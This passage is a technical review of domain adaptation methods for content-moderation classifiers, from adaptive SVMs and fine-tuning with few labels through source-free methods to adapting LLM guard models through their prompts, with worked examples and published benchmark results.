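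Setting the derivative with respect to α₂ to zero gives α₂ = α₁. The derivative with respect to α₁ then gives 2 − 2α₁ + α₁ = 0, so both multipliers are 2, which C = 4 allows. The correction is w = 2·(1, 0, 1) − 2·(1, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 2), and the adapted classifier is

f = 2x1 + 2x2 − 1

The abusive post now scores 1 and the harmless one still scores −1. A post with one known term and no coded term still scores 1, although the labelled set contained no such post.

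The harmless post gets as much weight as the abusive one, even though the source classifier already got it right. Without the harmless post, the best correction would be (1, 0, 1), which adds 1 to the score of every post, so an ordinary post with neither kind of term would reach the threshold of 0. Including the harmless post limits the correction to the coded term. The target set includes random traffic for the same reason.

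The source classifier also matters, because an ordinary SVM trained on the same two posts alone gives f = 2x2 − 1, which labels both correctly but recognises none of the known terms.

### What C trades

In this example, lowering C below 2 shrinks the correction without changing its direction. Both multipliers would be 2 at the optimum, so a smaller C limits each of them to C, and the abusive post then scores C − 1.

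| C | Both α | Correction w | Score of the abusive post | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | (0, 0, 2) | 1 | Caught with the full margin |
| 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | Exactly on the threshold |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0.5) | −0.5 | Still missed |

A small C keeps the adapted classifier close to the source classifier, and a large C makes it fit the target labels. The cap on α also limits how much any one labelled example can change the classifier. This gives some protection against a single wrong label, but it can also stop a single correct label from fixing an error.

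The cap is easiest to see with a Gaussian kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), which equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart. With this kernel, one example can change any score by at most C. If C = 1 and the source classifier scores a new kind of harmful post at −2.5, the team needs at least three labelled posts like it to raise the score to zero. Near-duplicates count towards that total. In the two-post example, four copies of each post at C = 0.5 would have the same effect as one copy of each at C = 2. A campaign that fills the labelled set with copies of one message therefore gets a larger correction than a single copy would.

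The kernel determines how far a correction spreads. A linear delta function applies everywhere, so the coded term raises the score of any post that contains it. A Gaussian delta function fades with distance from the labelled examples, so posts unlike any of them keep roughly their old scores. This is safer for detecting old tactics, but it can't easily shift all scores by the same amount, which is another reason to correct a uniform offset first.

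Neither kind of correction generalises to tactics that share no features with the labelled examples. If attackers replace the coded term with another, x2 drops to zero and the posts score −1 again.

C is hard to choose well with only a few labels. The obvious guide is leave-one-out error on the target set, and Kuzborskij and Orabona's stability results for the least-squares version suggest that this error is more reliable when the source classifier is good. A team can also check which labelled harmful posts still score below zero after the correction and how many random posts have crossed the threshold.

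### Tests on television news

Yang, Yan and Hauptmann applied the method to video in *Cross-Domain Video Concept Detection Using Adaptive SVMs* (2007). Adapting a classifier takes less computation than retraining one on all the source and target data, because the dual problem has only one variable per labeled target example, regardless of the size of the source set. A team without the source data can't retrain on it, so it needs to know instead whether adaptation performs better than both the source classifier alone and a new classifier trained only on the target labels.

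In 2008, Yang and Hauptmann made both comparisons on the TRECVID news video. Their source classifiers were 39 concept detectors trained on 9,322 shots from NBC, and their target was CNN. They split the 11,025 CNN shots by time, using the first 40% as a pool for labelling and the rest for testing. For each label count, they drew four random labelled sets and averaged the results.

The adapted detectors needed 50 labelled shots to match the mean average precision of new detectors trained on 400. On average, 7% of shots were positive for a concept, so 50 labels included three or four positive examples and 400 included about 28. The adapted detectors still performed better than new ones when the team used all 4,410 shots in the pool. The methods ranked in the same order when Yang and Hauptmann moved detectors from news to documentaries.

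The eightfold saving in labels partly reflects how useful the NBC detectors were before adaptation. With few labels, the adapted detectors were only slightly better than the unadapted ones. At that stage, running the unadapted NBC detectors on CNN would have given most of the advantage over a new detector without using any labels. Adaptation contributed more as labels accumulated.

The baseline may also have been weak. Yang and Hauptmann used the same Gaussian kernel and C = 1 for every method, settings that gave reasonable results in cross-validation. A new SVM trained on 50 examples might have done better with its own settings, and Gregori and colleagues showed in their work on prosthetic hands that careful tuning of the baseline can remove the whole benefit of transfer. Average precision measures only the ranking, so the experiment doesn't show whether the adapted scores were in the right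 place relative to the threshold.

With 1,600 labels per concept, adaptation gave the best detector for most concepts and a close second for the rest. For "person" and "sky", the NBC detector was already so good on CNN that adaptation could hardly improve it.

### Unlabelled target data made things worse

A team with 50 labelled posts usually has millions of unlabelled ones, which a transductive SVM can also use. It guesses labels for the unlabelled examples while it trains, and chooses the guesses and the boundary together so that the boundary runs through sparse regions of the data. Yang and Hauptmann trained one on all the labelled and unlabelled target shots, without the source classifier. It did worse than every other method in the test, including an SVM trained on the labelled shots alone.

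They attributed this to shots close together in the feature space often having different labels, which violates the method's assumption. Duan, Tsang and colleagues (2009), in *Domain Adaptation from Multiple Sources via Auxiliary Classifiers*, also found that a transductive SVM did worse than an ordinary SVM trained on the same labels. With an Arabic news channel as the target, the mean average precision was 22.6% for the transductive SVM and 25.5% for the ordinary one. They suspected that the training had settled on a poor solution and that the labelled examples were unrepresentative.

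Moderation data probably violate the assumption more often than television footage does. A threat and a news report quoting it may differ by only a few words, and people trying to evade a classifier have a reason to write posts that resemble harmless ones.

### Combining several source classifiers

The simplest way to adapt several source classifiers is to average their scores, treat the average as a single source, and learn one delta function. Yang, Yan and Hauptmann did this in 2007, with equal weights. Yang and Hauptmann's later method, the multi-adaptive SVM, learns the weights as well:

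f(x) = Σ t_k f_k(x) + w·φ(x)

where f_k is the k-th source classifier and t_k its weight. Training minimises ½‖w‖² + ½B‖t‖² + C Σ ξ_i under the usual margin constraints, so B controls how strongly it discourages reliance on the sources. The solution for each weight is

t_k = (1/B) Σ α_i y_i f_k(x_i)

The product y_i f_k(x_i) is positive when source k classifies example i correctly and negative otherwise. A source therefore gets a large weight when it correctly classifies the examples with large α, which are the hard ones. In the dual, the sources appear only in an extra kernel term, (1/B) Σ f_k(x_i) f_k(x_j). The method is thus equivalent to an ordinary SVM that takes the source scores as additional features.

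This equivalence makes the method easy to run with standard software, but it also changes what happens when labels are scarce. When C is very small, the single-source method falls back on the source classifier, whereas the multi-adaptive SVM falls back on a score of zero because it penalises the source weights. In the two-post example with one source, B = 1 and C = 4, the learned source weight is 0.5 and the result is f = x1 + 2x2 − 1. Both labelled posts score correctly, but a post with one known abusive term drops from 1 to 0, exactly on the threshold. This happens because the labelled set contained no evidence that the source classifier's knowledge of old terms was worth keeping. Adding that post to the labelled set would restore its margin.

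On CNN, with the other five channels as sources, the multi-adaptive SVM outperformed adaptation from the best single channel. Yang and Hauptmann compared its learned weights with equal weights and with "oracle" weights set in proportion to each source's true performance on CNN. The learned weights beat the equal ones, but they fell well short of the oracle weights when labels were few and caught up only as labels increased. This fits the earlier point that a tiny labelled set is a poor basis for choosing among sources.

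Duan and colleagues provide an outside test of the adaptive SVM, although they were promoting a competing method. They used five channels as sources and gave each method 360 labelled frames from the Arabic channel. Their adaptive SVM used fixed weights based on how similar each source's data were to the target's, so it was closer to the 2007 version than to the multi-adaptive one.

| Method | Mean average precision over 36 concepts | Average time to score about 15,000 frames |
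|---|---|---|
| New SVM, target labels only | 25.5% | 22 seconds |
| Average of the five source classifiers | 26.4% | 1,063 seconds |
| Adaptive SVM | 28.1% | 10,810 seconds |
| Average of the five sources and the new SVM | 28.8% | 1,085 seconds |
| Domain Adaptation Machine | 30.9% | 35 seconds |

The adaptive SVM (28.1%) beat the source classifiers and the new SVM, but a plain average of those two kinds of classifier did slightly better (28.8%). The difference is small and comes from a single target channel, so it doesn't show that averaging is better. Averaging still belongs among the baselines, since it did about as well and needs no special training. For rare concepts such as "bus" and "court", the new SVM beat the adaptation methods, probably because the sources' few positive examples looked too different from those on the Arabic channel.

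Scoring took a long time because Duan and colleagues gave the adaptive SVM 50 source classifiers, ten for each channel with different kernel settings, and it had to run all of them on every frame. The classifiers had 86,104 support vectors in total. Using a single source classifier would have been much faster, but the adaptive SVM always takes at least as long to run as its source.

Their own method, the Domain Adaptation Machine, runs the source classifiers only once, on 4,000 unlabelled target frames. It then trains a new classifier to match their scores closely on those frames while also fitting the labelled ones. The new classifier works without the source classifiers, which looks attractive for a team that pays a vendor for each score. However, it also learns the sources' mistakes on the unlabelled data, including any harmful posts they miss, and only the labelled examples can correct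 them. The version in the table used 200 source classifiers. With the same 50 as the adaptive SVM, it reached 29.8%.

### Does staying close to the source narrow the margin?

An ordinary SVM gets a wide margin by keeping its weight vector short, but the adaptive SVM keeps only its correction to the source classifier short. In *Cross-Domain Learning Methods for High-Level Visual Concept Classification* (2008), Jiang, Zavesky and colleagues objected that the adaptive SVM therefore isn't trained to have a wide margin on the target data. They thought this was reasonable when the target data resemble the source data, but a problem when the two differ and the target set is large enough to learn from.

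Aytar and Zisserman, in *Tabula Rasa* (2011), made the objection precise for linear classifiers. Let v be the full weight vector of the adapted classifier, w_s the source's weight vector scaled to length 1, and θ the angle between them. The penalty on distance from the source is then

‖v − Γw_s‖² = ‖v‖² − 2Γ‖v‖ cos θ + Γ²

where Γ sets how strongly the source pulls. Setting Γ to the source vector's original length gives the adaptive SVM described above. The first term is the ordinary SVM's penalty, and the last is a constant. The middle term rewards a small angle, which is the intended transfer, but it also rewards a long v, and a longer v means a narrower margin. For a fixed angle below 90°, the penalty is smallest when v has length Γ cos θ, whereas the ordinary SVM's penalty is smallest at length zero. Turning up Γ to get more transfer thus also weakens the search for a wide margin. When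 Aytar and Zisserman trained on one positive image, the adaptive SVM's weight vector was almost ten times as long as the ordinary SVM's.

The two-post example shows the same effect. The adapted boundary, x1 + x2 = ½, is 0.35 from each post, while the ordinary SVM's boundary, x2 = ½, is 0.5 from each. But the ordinary SVM gets its wider margin by giving no weight to the known abusive terms. In content moderation, old tactics continue alongside new ones, so it may be worth accepting the narrower margin to keep using those terms.

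Aytar and Zisserman's alternative, the projective model transfer SVM, penalises only the change of direction:

minimise ‖v‖² + Γ‖Pv‖² + C Σ ξ_i
subject to v·w_s ≥ 0 and the usual margin constraints

The matrix P removes the part of v that points along w_s, so ‖Pv‖ equals ‖v‖ sin θ. Raising Γ now turns v towards w_s without also favouring a longer v. The condition v·w_s ≥ 0 excludes solutions that point away from w_s. The method needs the source's weight vector, so it doesn't work when the source classifier is a black box.

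They tested both methods on image detectors, transferring from one type of object to another (for example, using a motorbike detector to help train a bicycle detector). The table gives average precision as a mean over five random orders of the training images.

| Source and target | Positive images | Source alone | No transfer | Adaptive SVM | Projective SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorbike to bicycle | 1 | 44.7% | 26.9% | 51.3% | 54.9% |
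| Motorbike to bicycle | 5 | 44.7% | 52.5% | 58.1% | 56.8% |
| Cow to horse | 1 | 26.1% | 5.2% | 23.6% | 22.7% |
| Cow to horse | 5 | 26.1% | 28.7% | 37.7% | 34.8% |
| Horse to bicycle | 1 | 0.9% | 26.9% | 6.0% | 27.8% |
| Horse to bicycle | 5 | 0.9% | 52.5% | 45.4% | 56.0% |

With a suitable source, the two methods perform about equally well, given that results often varied by five to ten points between orderings. With a single horse image, both did worse than the unadapted cow detector. The methods differ much more with an unsuitable source. The horse detector is almost useless for finding bicycles, and staying close to it lowered the adaptive SVM's score by 21 points with one image and 7 with five, while the projective method's score did not drop. A team that first checks the source's ranking on the target, as the previous section recommends, would reject the horse detector anyway, so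 the projective method's advantage matters most when the labelled set is too small for a reliable check.

The projective method can do much worse than the adaptive SVM when the target example is poor. Aytar and Zisserman ranked the bicycle images by the motorbike detector's score and trained on one image at a time. With an image from the lowest-ranked group, mostly blurred or partly hidden bicycles, the adaptive SVM averaged 42.4% and the projective one only 27.8%. They advised removing low-scoring examples or giving them little weight. This makes sense for blurred photographs but would be harmful in moderation, because the violating posts with the lowest source scores are often the successful evasions that the team most needs to learn from.

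The projective method can also fail to transfer anything from the source, as the two-post example shows. If the offset is kept outside the penalty, as Aytar and Zisserman do, and C is large enough to fit both posts, the method gives f = 2x2 − 1. This happens because neither post contains a known term and the objective does not reward weight along the source's direction. The problem is less likely with images, which share most of their features. With sparse features such as word counts, a team using this method would need labelled examples of the old tactics to keep detecting them.

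Transfer also becomes less useful as labels accumulate. When Aytar and Zisserman specialised a general detector of four-legged animals to horses, the adaptive SVM scored 21.2% with one positive image, compared with 3.6% for an ordinary SVM. The two were almost level at 20 images, and at 50 the ordinary SVM scored higher, 47.1% to 45.4%. The researchers kept Γ fixed throughout and suggested lowering it as the training set grows.

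### Methods that keep some of the source data

Jiang and colleagues' cross-domain SVM instead trains a new SVM on the target examples together with the source classifier's support vectors, which are the source examples that determined the old boundary. Each source support vector gets a weight based on its average similarity to the target examples, measured with a Gaussian function. The upper limit on α is C for a target example, as before, and C times this weight for a source support vector. Source support vectors far from the target data therefore have little influence on the new boundary.

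The method had a mean average precision of 0.263 when Jiang and colleagues moved from news to documentary footage, compared with 0.248 for training on the target data alone and 0.257 for training on all the source and target data. However, their target training set had 17,520 labelled frames, so the result is little evidence of how well the method adapts with a few dozen. They also ran the adaptive SVM but gave no overall average for it.

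Cross-domain SVMs of this kind are not strictly source-free, because their support vectors are source examples. If law or policy forbids a team to keep the original posts, the team probably can't keep the support vectors either, even as lists of features.

The same problem can arise less visibly with the adaptive SVM. If the source classifier is an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, its file includes its support vectors, because the classifier compares each new input with them. The adaptation doesn't use them as training data, but the team still holds them. The team can avoid this by calling the source classifier through a service that returns only scores. The adapted classifier also stores every labelled target example that received weight. If the delta function is linear, the team can instead compute w once and delete the examples.

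### Adaptive SVMs and newer features

*Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines to Enable Efficient Transfer Learning for Seizure Detection* (de Rooij and Hunyadi, 2025) builds on the adaptive SVM to adapt a detector trained on many patients' brain recordings to one patient, using a little of that patient's data. An adaptive SVM keeps all the source's support vectors and adds new ones, so it would be too large for a wearable device. De Rooij and Hunyadi keep the penalty on distance from the source but store the weights in a compressed form whose size doesn't grow during adaptation. They report that the adapted detector outperformed both the general one and one trained on the patient alone, with about 100 times fewer parameters than an adaptive SVM.

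For text and images, the strongest alternative to the adaptive SVM is now a plain SVM trained on features from a large neural network. The television experiments used a few hundred numbers describing colour, texture and edges, and with such crude features a new classifier needed hundreds of labels. *FiSeR* (2026), a method for detecting AI-generated images, needs far fewer with better features. It trains a network on one collection of images, freezes it, and fits a new SVM to its features with 5, 10 or 20 labelled images per class from another collection. The AUROC reaches about 0.99 with 20 per class. The new SVM uses the old network's features but not its scores.

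That figure is somewhat optimistic, because the network already ranked images from the new collections well without any target labels, and the experiment used whichever of its layers gave the best AUROC. A team with 40 labels would find it hard to choose that layer reliably. Even so, there is little reason to leave the new SVM out of the comparison, since a team that can extract such features can train an adaptive SVM and an ordinary one on them in minutes, using the same labels. The adaptive one should do better on old tactics that the labelled set doesn't cover, as it did in the two-post example, so the comparison should include some posts that use those tactics.

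## Adapting a neural classifier without overfitting

Fitting a new SVM to a frozen network's features changes only the last step of the classifier. A team that has the network's weights can also change the earlier steps, which helps when the old features miss something that matters in the new domain. Changing them with few labels risks overfitting. ResNet-50, the image network used for many of the results below, has about 25 million weights. A network of that size can fit 40 labelled examples, including any wrong labels, in many different ways, most of which work badly on new inputs.

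### How much of the network to change

A neural classifier f has two parts. A feature extractor g turns the input into a list of numbers, and a head h, usually a single linear layer, turns those numbers into scores, so f(x) = h(g(x)).

The smallest change is to train only the head, which is called linear probing. If g produces 256 numbers and there are two classes, the head has 512 weights and two offsets. This leaves much less room for overfitting, but the head can't recover information that g discards. If g gives the same features to an innocent emoji and to the one that has become a code for drug sales, no head can separate them.

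A team can also adjust the network's normalisation statistics. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a stored mean from each feature and divide by a stored standard deviation. Both come from the source data, so they are wrong if, say, the new images are darker. Recomputing them from a few target images gives noisy values, so LCCS (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) mixes the stored statistics with statistics from the labelled target set and learns only the mixing coefficients. It first finds a good starting mix, the same for every layer, and then refines the coefficients by gradient descent. Most language models compute their normalisation statistics afresh for each input instead of storing them, so LCCS suits image classifiers better than text classifiers.

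Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the usual choice for language models. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds a correction BA, where B has only r columns and A has only r rows. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 131,072 at r = 16. That is under 1% as many, but still thousands per label for a team with 40 labels, so LoRA saves memory but doesn't prevent overfitting by itself. Its success in moderation is also weak evidence that it works with few labels. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes Roblox Guard 1.0, a moderation model trained with LoRA at r = 16, but on more than 384,000 instructions.

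Fine-tuning changes all the weights. Each update to the feature extractor depends on the head's current errors, so a head that fits the target badly causes large changes to the features early in training. Because these changes are based on only a few dozen examples, they can damage features needed to classify other inputs. LP-FT, short for linear probing then fine-tuning, trains the head first and then the whole network. The head then starts fine-tuning with smaller errors on the labelled examples, so the features change less.

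### Penalising distance from the source weights

L2-SP also trains all the weights but charges for moving them. If w_s is the vector of source weights, it solves

minimise (1/m) Σ loss(f_w(x_i), y_i) + α‖w − w_s‖²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary weight decay penalises ‖w‖² instead, which pulls the network towards zero and away from what it learned on the source. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, found L2-SP much more effective than ordinary weight decay and recommended it as the standard baseline. *T-GD* (2020) uses it to adapt a detector of AI-generated images, with the source penalty on the convolutional layers and ordinary weight decay on the final layer.

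This is the adaptive SVM's regulariser moved into weight space. For a linear classifier with fixed features, w − w_s is the weight vector of the delta function, so the two penalties are identical and only the loss differs. The likeness holds approximately for a network too, as long as the weights move very little. Then

f_w(x) ≈ f_s(x) + (w − w_s)·∇f_s(x)

where ∇f_s(x) lists how much the score of x changes with each weight. The network behaves like an adaptive SVM that uses these sensitivities as its features.

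A network stops resembling an adaptive SVM when its weights move further. In an adaptive SVM, the length of the correction times the length of φ(x) bounds the change in any score. A network has no such fixed bound. In the tiny network f(x) = a·b·x, raising both weights by 0.1 changes the score by 0.21x if they start at 1, but by 2.01x if they start at 10. Distance in weight space can also overstate a change. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections may move the weights a long way, but it leaves every score the same. The adaptive SVM's training problem also has a single best solution, whereas a network's result depends on the learning rate and on when training stops as well.

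The L2-SP penalty, which keeps weights close to their source values, may add little to careful training when labels are few. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning is All You Need for Source-free Domain Adaptation*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2023) compared L2-SP with plain fine-tuning on two image benchmarks, at one, three and five labels per class. The two methods' accuracies differed by at most half a percentage point in all six comparisons. Training for only 1,000 steps, with a learning rate chosen on held-out labels, probably kept the weights close to the source even without the penalty.

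### SHOT and the trouble with unlabelled data

*Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) introduced SHOT, the method mentioned earlier that uses no target labels. SHOT freezes the source head and retrains the feature extractor on unlabelled target inputs until their features suit that head.

SHOT's objective has three parts. An entropy term rewards confident predictions on each input. A diversity term rewards predicting all the classes equally often across the inputs, because otherwise the network could satisfy the entropy term by giving every input the same label. The third part trains the network on guessed labels. To guess them, SHOT averages the features of each predicted class to get a centre, gives each input the label of its nearest centre, then recomputes the centres and assigns the labels again.

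The diversity term accounts for much of the method's gain in accuracy. On Office-Home, a benchmark of 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles, the source model was 60.2% accurate. Training with the entropy term alone lowered accuracy to 55.5%, adding the diversity term raised it to 70.5%, and the full method reached 71.8%.

In content moderation, the same diversity term favours the wrong answer. With two classes, it equals Σ p̂_k ln p̂_k, where p̂_k is the average predicted probability of class k, and SHOT tries to minimise it. If one post in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier confidently labels every post correctly, the term is −0.008. If it confidently labels half of all posts harmful, the term falls to −0.693. SHOT's other two terms may counteract this push towards an even split.

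Ma, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Transfer for Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, also identified a problem with the entropy term, which makes the network more confident in its wrong predictions as well as its right ones. If the source classifier labelled an evasive post harmless, the adapted network would give it the same label with near certainty. To correct this, they spread the few true labels and the network's most confident predictions to neighbouring inputs in the feature space. This assumes that neighbours share a label, which is the assumption Yang and Hauptmann blamed for the transductive SVM's poor results on television footage.

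Lee and colleagues tested adaptation on unlabelled data that violate the assumptions. In one Office-Home test, the source model knew 25 classes. Adapting with SHOT raised its accuracy from 64.4% to 73.2% when the unlabelled images came only from those classes, but only to 66.7% when they also included the other 40. TerraIncognita contains photographs of wild animals from camera locations with very different mixes of species. On this dataset, SHOT lowered the average accuracy per class from 29.2% to 25.7%, while fine-tuning on one labelled image per class instead raised it to 39.2%.

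SHOT's settings are also hard to choose without labels. Lee and colleagues tried five learning rates on Office-Home, and the worst gave an accuracy 13.5 points below the best. A published criterion for choosing settings from unlabelled data did not correlate positively with accuracy.

### Why fine-tuning on a few labels can work

Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning the whole network did not overfit badly, even with one label per class. They suggested this was because the source classifier had already learned the classes. To test this on Office-Home, they started instead from a general-purpose network trained on ImageNet.

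| Starting network | Labels per class | Last layer only | All weights | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 42.6% | 31.7% | 42.6% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 60.7% | 53.4% | 60.3% |
| Source classifier | 1 | 62.3% | 64.5% | 63.6% |
| Source classifier | 3 | 66.1% | 70.4% | 71.9% |

Training all the weights was 7 to 11 points worse than training only the last layer when starting from a model pretrained on ImageNet, but 2 to 4 points better when starting from the source classifier. So a team should be wary of fully fine-tuning a general language model on a small target set, but has more reason to try full fine-tuning if its source classifier already detects the same kind of harm.

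The experiments used more labels than they appear to. Three labels per class on Office-Home is 195 labelled images, all of which help to adapt the same feature extractor. A moderation team with two classes would have six. Lee and colleagues also held out one extra label per class to choose the learning rate. They did this with three training labels per class and used the same rate in the other experiments, so even the one-label results depend on a choice that took four labels per class.

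### Asymmetric co-training, step by step

Li and Wu designed asymmetric co-training for this few-label setting. It starts with two copies of a source network that has one feature extractor and two heads, both trained on the source data. One copy stays frozen and stands in for the missing source data, while the other learns from the target labels. A team with an ordinary one-headed classifier would have to add a second head and make it slightly different from the first, because identical heads would receive identical updates and stay identical.

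The method then creates altered versions of each labelled image. Weak augmentation crops or flips the image, while strong augmentation applies a larger set of automatically chosen transformations. Text is harder to alter without changing its correct label. A cropped photograph of a bicycle usually still shows a bicycle, but removing two words from a threat may leave a harmless sentence.

Training alternates between two steps. Step one updates the feature extractor and both heads, using three losses for each head:

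- Label-smoothed cross-entropy fits the true labels but asks for slightly less than full confidence. With two classes and a smoothing value of 0.1, the target for the correct class is 0.95 instead of 1.
- Entropy rewards confident predictions, as in SHOT, but only on the labelled images.
- Reverse cross-entropy, −Σ p(k) log q(k), compares the adapted head's probabilities p with the frozen source head's probabilities q. It is large when the adapted head favours a class that the source thought unlikely.

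The reverse cross-entropy has the same purpose as the adaptive SVM's penalty, but it measures the change in predictions instead of the length of a correction. It also penalizes some corrections that a moderation team needs. If the source gives a harmful post only a 1% chance of being harmful, raising that to 95% increases this loss from about 0.06 to 4.4. If the source had given the post 40%, the loss at 95% would be only 0.9. The penalty is therefore largest for correcting the source's most confident mistakes, and successful evasions are likely to be among them.

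Step two freezes the feature extractor and trains only the heads, with the same three losses and a measure of disagreement. If the heads give probabilities p₁ and p₂, the disagreement is 1 − p₁·p₂, the chance that labels drawn from the two heads would differ. For example, it is 0.26 for (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2). Li and Wu's abstract describes reducing the disagreement, but their formula for step two subtracts it from the loss, so minimising the loss increases the disagreement.

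The contradiction matters little in practice, because the disagreement term had almost no effect. On four Office-31 tasks with one label per class, the full method scored 79.15%, compared with 79.08% without the term. The score fell by 0.3 points without the comparison with the frozen source, 0.7 without the strong and weak augmentation, and 2.5 without the label-smoothed cross-entropy. For comparison, changing which images were labelled moved the Office-Home average by up to 0.6 points.

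### How much asymmetric co-training gains

The table compares its accuracies with those Lee and colleagues reported for simpler methods. Unadapted source models scored 77.6% on Office-31 and 59.3% on Office-Home. SHOT reached 87.8% and 69.9% using many unlabelled images and no labels.

| Method | Office-31, 1 label per class | Office-31, 5 labels | Office-Home, 1 label | Office-Home, 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
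| LCCS | 79.2% | 89.2% | 60.5% | 68.2% |
| L2-SP | 83.0% | 90.2% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.9% | 90.1% | 64.5% | 73.4% |
| LP-FT | 82.9% | 90.9% | 63.6% | 74.6% |
| Asymmetric co-training | 85.8% | 92.6% | 64.9% | 75.8% |

With one label per class, SHOT beat every other method in the table, but with five it beat only LCCS, and only on Office-Home. LCCS may look worse here than it should, because Lee and colleagues ran it with its published settings but tuned the learning rate for fine-tuning. On VisDA-2017, which moves from computer-generated images to photographs, co-training reached 86.4% with 50 labels per class, compared with 86.2% for LP-FT and 81.8% for SHOT.

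Asymmetric co-training leads the next-best method in each column of the table by 0.4 to 2.8 points, but the methods weren't compared under the same conditions. Li and Wu tested it on every target image outside the labelled set, but copied the other methods' figures from Lee and colleagues, who tested on a random fifth of the target images. Li and Wu also trained for 30,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for plain fine-tuning and 2,000 for LP-FT.

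Their largest claimed advantage, on TerraIncognita, is even less certain. They report 52.6% with one label per class, against 39.2% for fine-tuning. But they describe their figure as overall accuracy, while Lee and colleagues averaged the accuracy of each class. When some species are much more common than others, a classifier can have high overall accuracy but a low average across classes.

It is also unclear how Li and Wu chose their settings. They put every image outside the labelled set into the test set, leaving none for validation. Yet their learning rates and schedules differ between benchmarks, and they don't report the loss weights or how they set them. If test accuracy influenced any of these choices, the reported results are higher than a team without test labels should expect. Lee and colleagues' approach is easier to copy because they used one label per class for validation and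 tried only four learning rates.

A team with a few dozen labels could first retrain only the last layer, then try LP-FT with a low learning rate, and choose between the two by cross-validation on the labelled set. Asymmetric co-training is more complex and has not yet shown a clear benefit under those conditions.

### Generating examples between the domains

A team can create more training data instead of restricting the network. Few-shot hypothesis adaptation does this with a source classifier and at most seven labelled target examples per class. TOHAN, a method from 2021, trains a generator to produce inputs that the source classifier assigns to a chosen class and that resemble the labelled target examples. These inputs are meant to bridge the source and target domains. The classifier then trains on the labelled examples and learns to produce similar features for generated and real examples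 of the same class.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity-enhancing Generative Network for Few-shot Hypothesis Adaptation*, found that TOHAN's generator often produced near-copies of the target examples. When they adapted a classifier from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, adding generated images stopped helping after about 35. Their method, DEG-Net, adds a penalty when the generated images' features depend too closely on one another.

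With seven labels per class, DEG-Net reached 34.9% accuracy on that task, compared with 33.2% for TOHAN, 28.3% for fine-tuning and 24.1% without adaptation. On an easier task, between two sets of handwritten digits, it reached 92.1% with seven labels per class. With one label per class, it reached 83.1%, below TOHAN's 87.7%.

On VisDA-2017 with ten labels per class, DEG-Net beat TOHAN by 66.4% to 64.8%, but Dong and colleagues didn't report a result for plain fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues reached 81.2% by fine-tuning with the same number of labels. The networks and test conditions may differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that generating data is worse, but it gives little reason to start with the more complicated method.

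### No attacker in the image benchmarks

The shift in all these image benchmarks is natural. It comes from a change of camera, artistic style or location, or from a move from computer graphics to photographs. No attacker chose the images to fool the source classifier or changed them after the adaptation. The results therefore do not directly measure how well these methods resist evasion.

They may also be too encouraging about fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues attribute its success to what the two domains have in common. A clip-art bicycle, for example, still has wheels and a frame. But people who want to evade a classifier try to remove the features it has learned to associate with harm. If they succeed, the source classifier's knowledge of the class helps less, and the team's results could be closer to the ImageNet rows of the table, where training all the weights did more harm than good.

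### Adapting through the prompt

A guard model is a language model that classifies content as allowed or not. A team can often adapt one without changing its weights, by adding labelled examples to the prompt or rewriting the policy there. For the drug-sale emoji, one new sentence explaining the code might replace dozens of labels. As *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) notes, this ease is the main attraction of putting the policy in the prompt, but the approach isn't stable enough to rely on alone.

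*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on posts from the social network Bluesky. One prompt contained the full written policy, about 3,000 words. The other contained short label definitions and past moderation decisions, with ten examples per label and ten safe posts. The table shows results on 1,000 random posts, of which the researchers labeled 2.7% harmful. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both are high.

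| Model | Policy: precision | Policy: recall | Policy: F1 | Examples: precision | Examples: recall | Examples: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

The two prompts gave similar F1 scores but sometimes very different operating points. When the prompt included examples, Gemma 4 caught many more of the harmful posts, but its false flags more than doubled. The examples may have lowered its effective threshold without improving how it ranks posts, and yes-or-no answers aren't enough to tell. Each harmful post accounts for about four points of recall, so small differences in recall are weak evidence.

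Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute with the written policy and about 10 with the examples. Typical examples of each label worked best, while choosing the past decisions most similar to each new post made the models flag too many posts. Majumdar and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the same examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning on them would work better than putting them in the prompt. RapidResponseBench, which tests adaptation to new jailbreaks, does include fine-tuned guards.

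A guard model trained on one list of harms may not follow another. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44 with the same policy. Shieldstral, a guard model trained to accept different policies, didn't solve the problem either. It caught 96% of the harmful posts but flagged 34% of all posts. Both guards were trained mainly on conversations with AI systems, so the change to social media posts may explain part of the gap.

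Longer policies create further difficulties. On *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar policies, the best model, GPT-5.5, averaged only 54.2% on the main measure. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a guard model built to read policies, scored 23.6% when it checked the whole policy at once and 52.4% when it checked one rule at a time. Splitting a policy this way is worth trying with a smaller guard, though it requires more calls per post. Letting the guard reason before it answers can also help. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), reasoning guards did 3–4% better than non-reasoning ones on custom policies.

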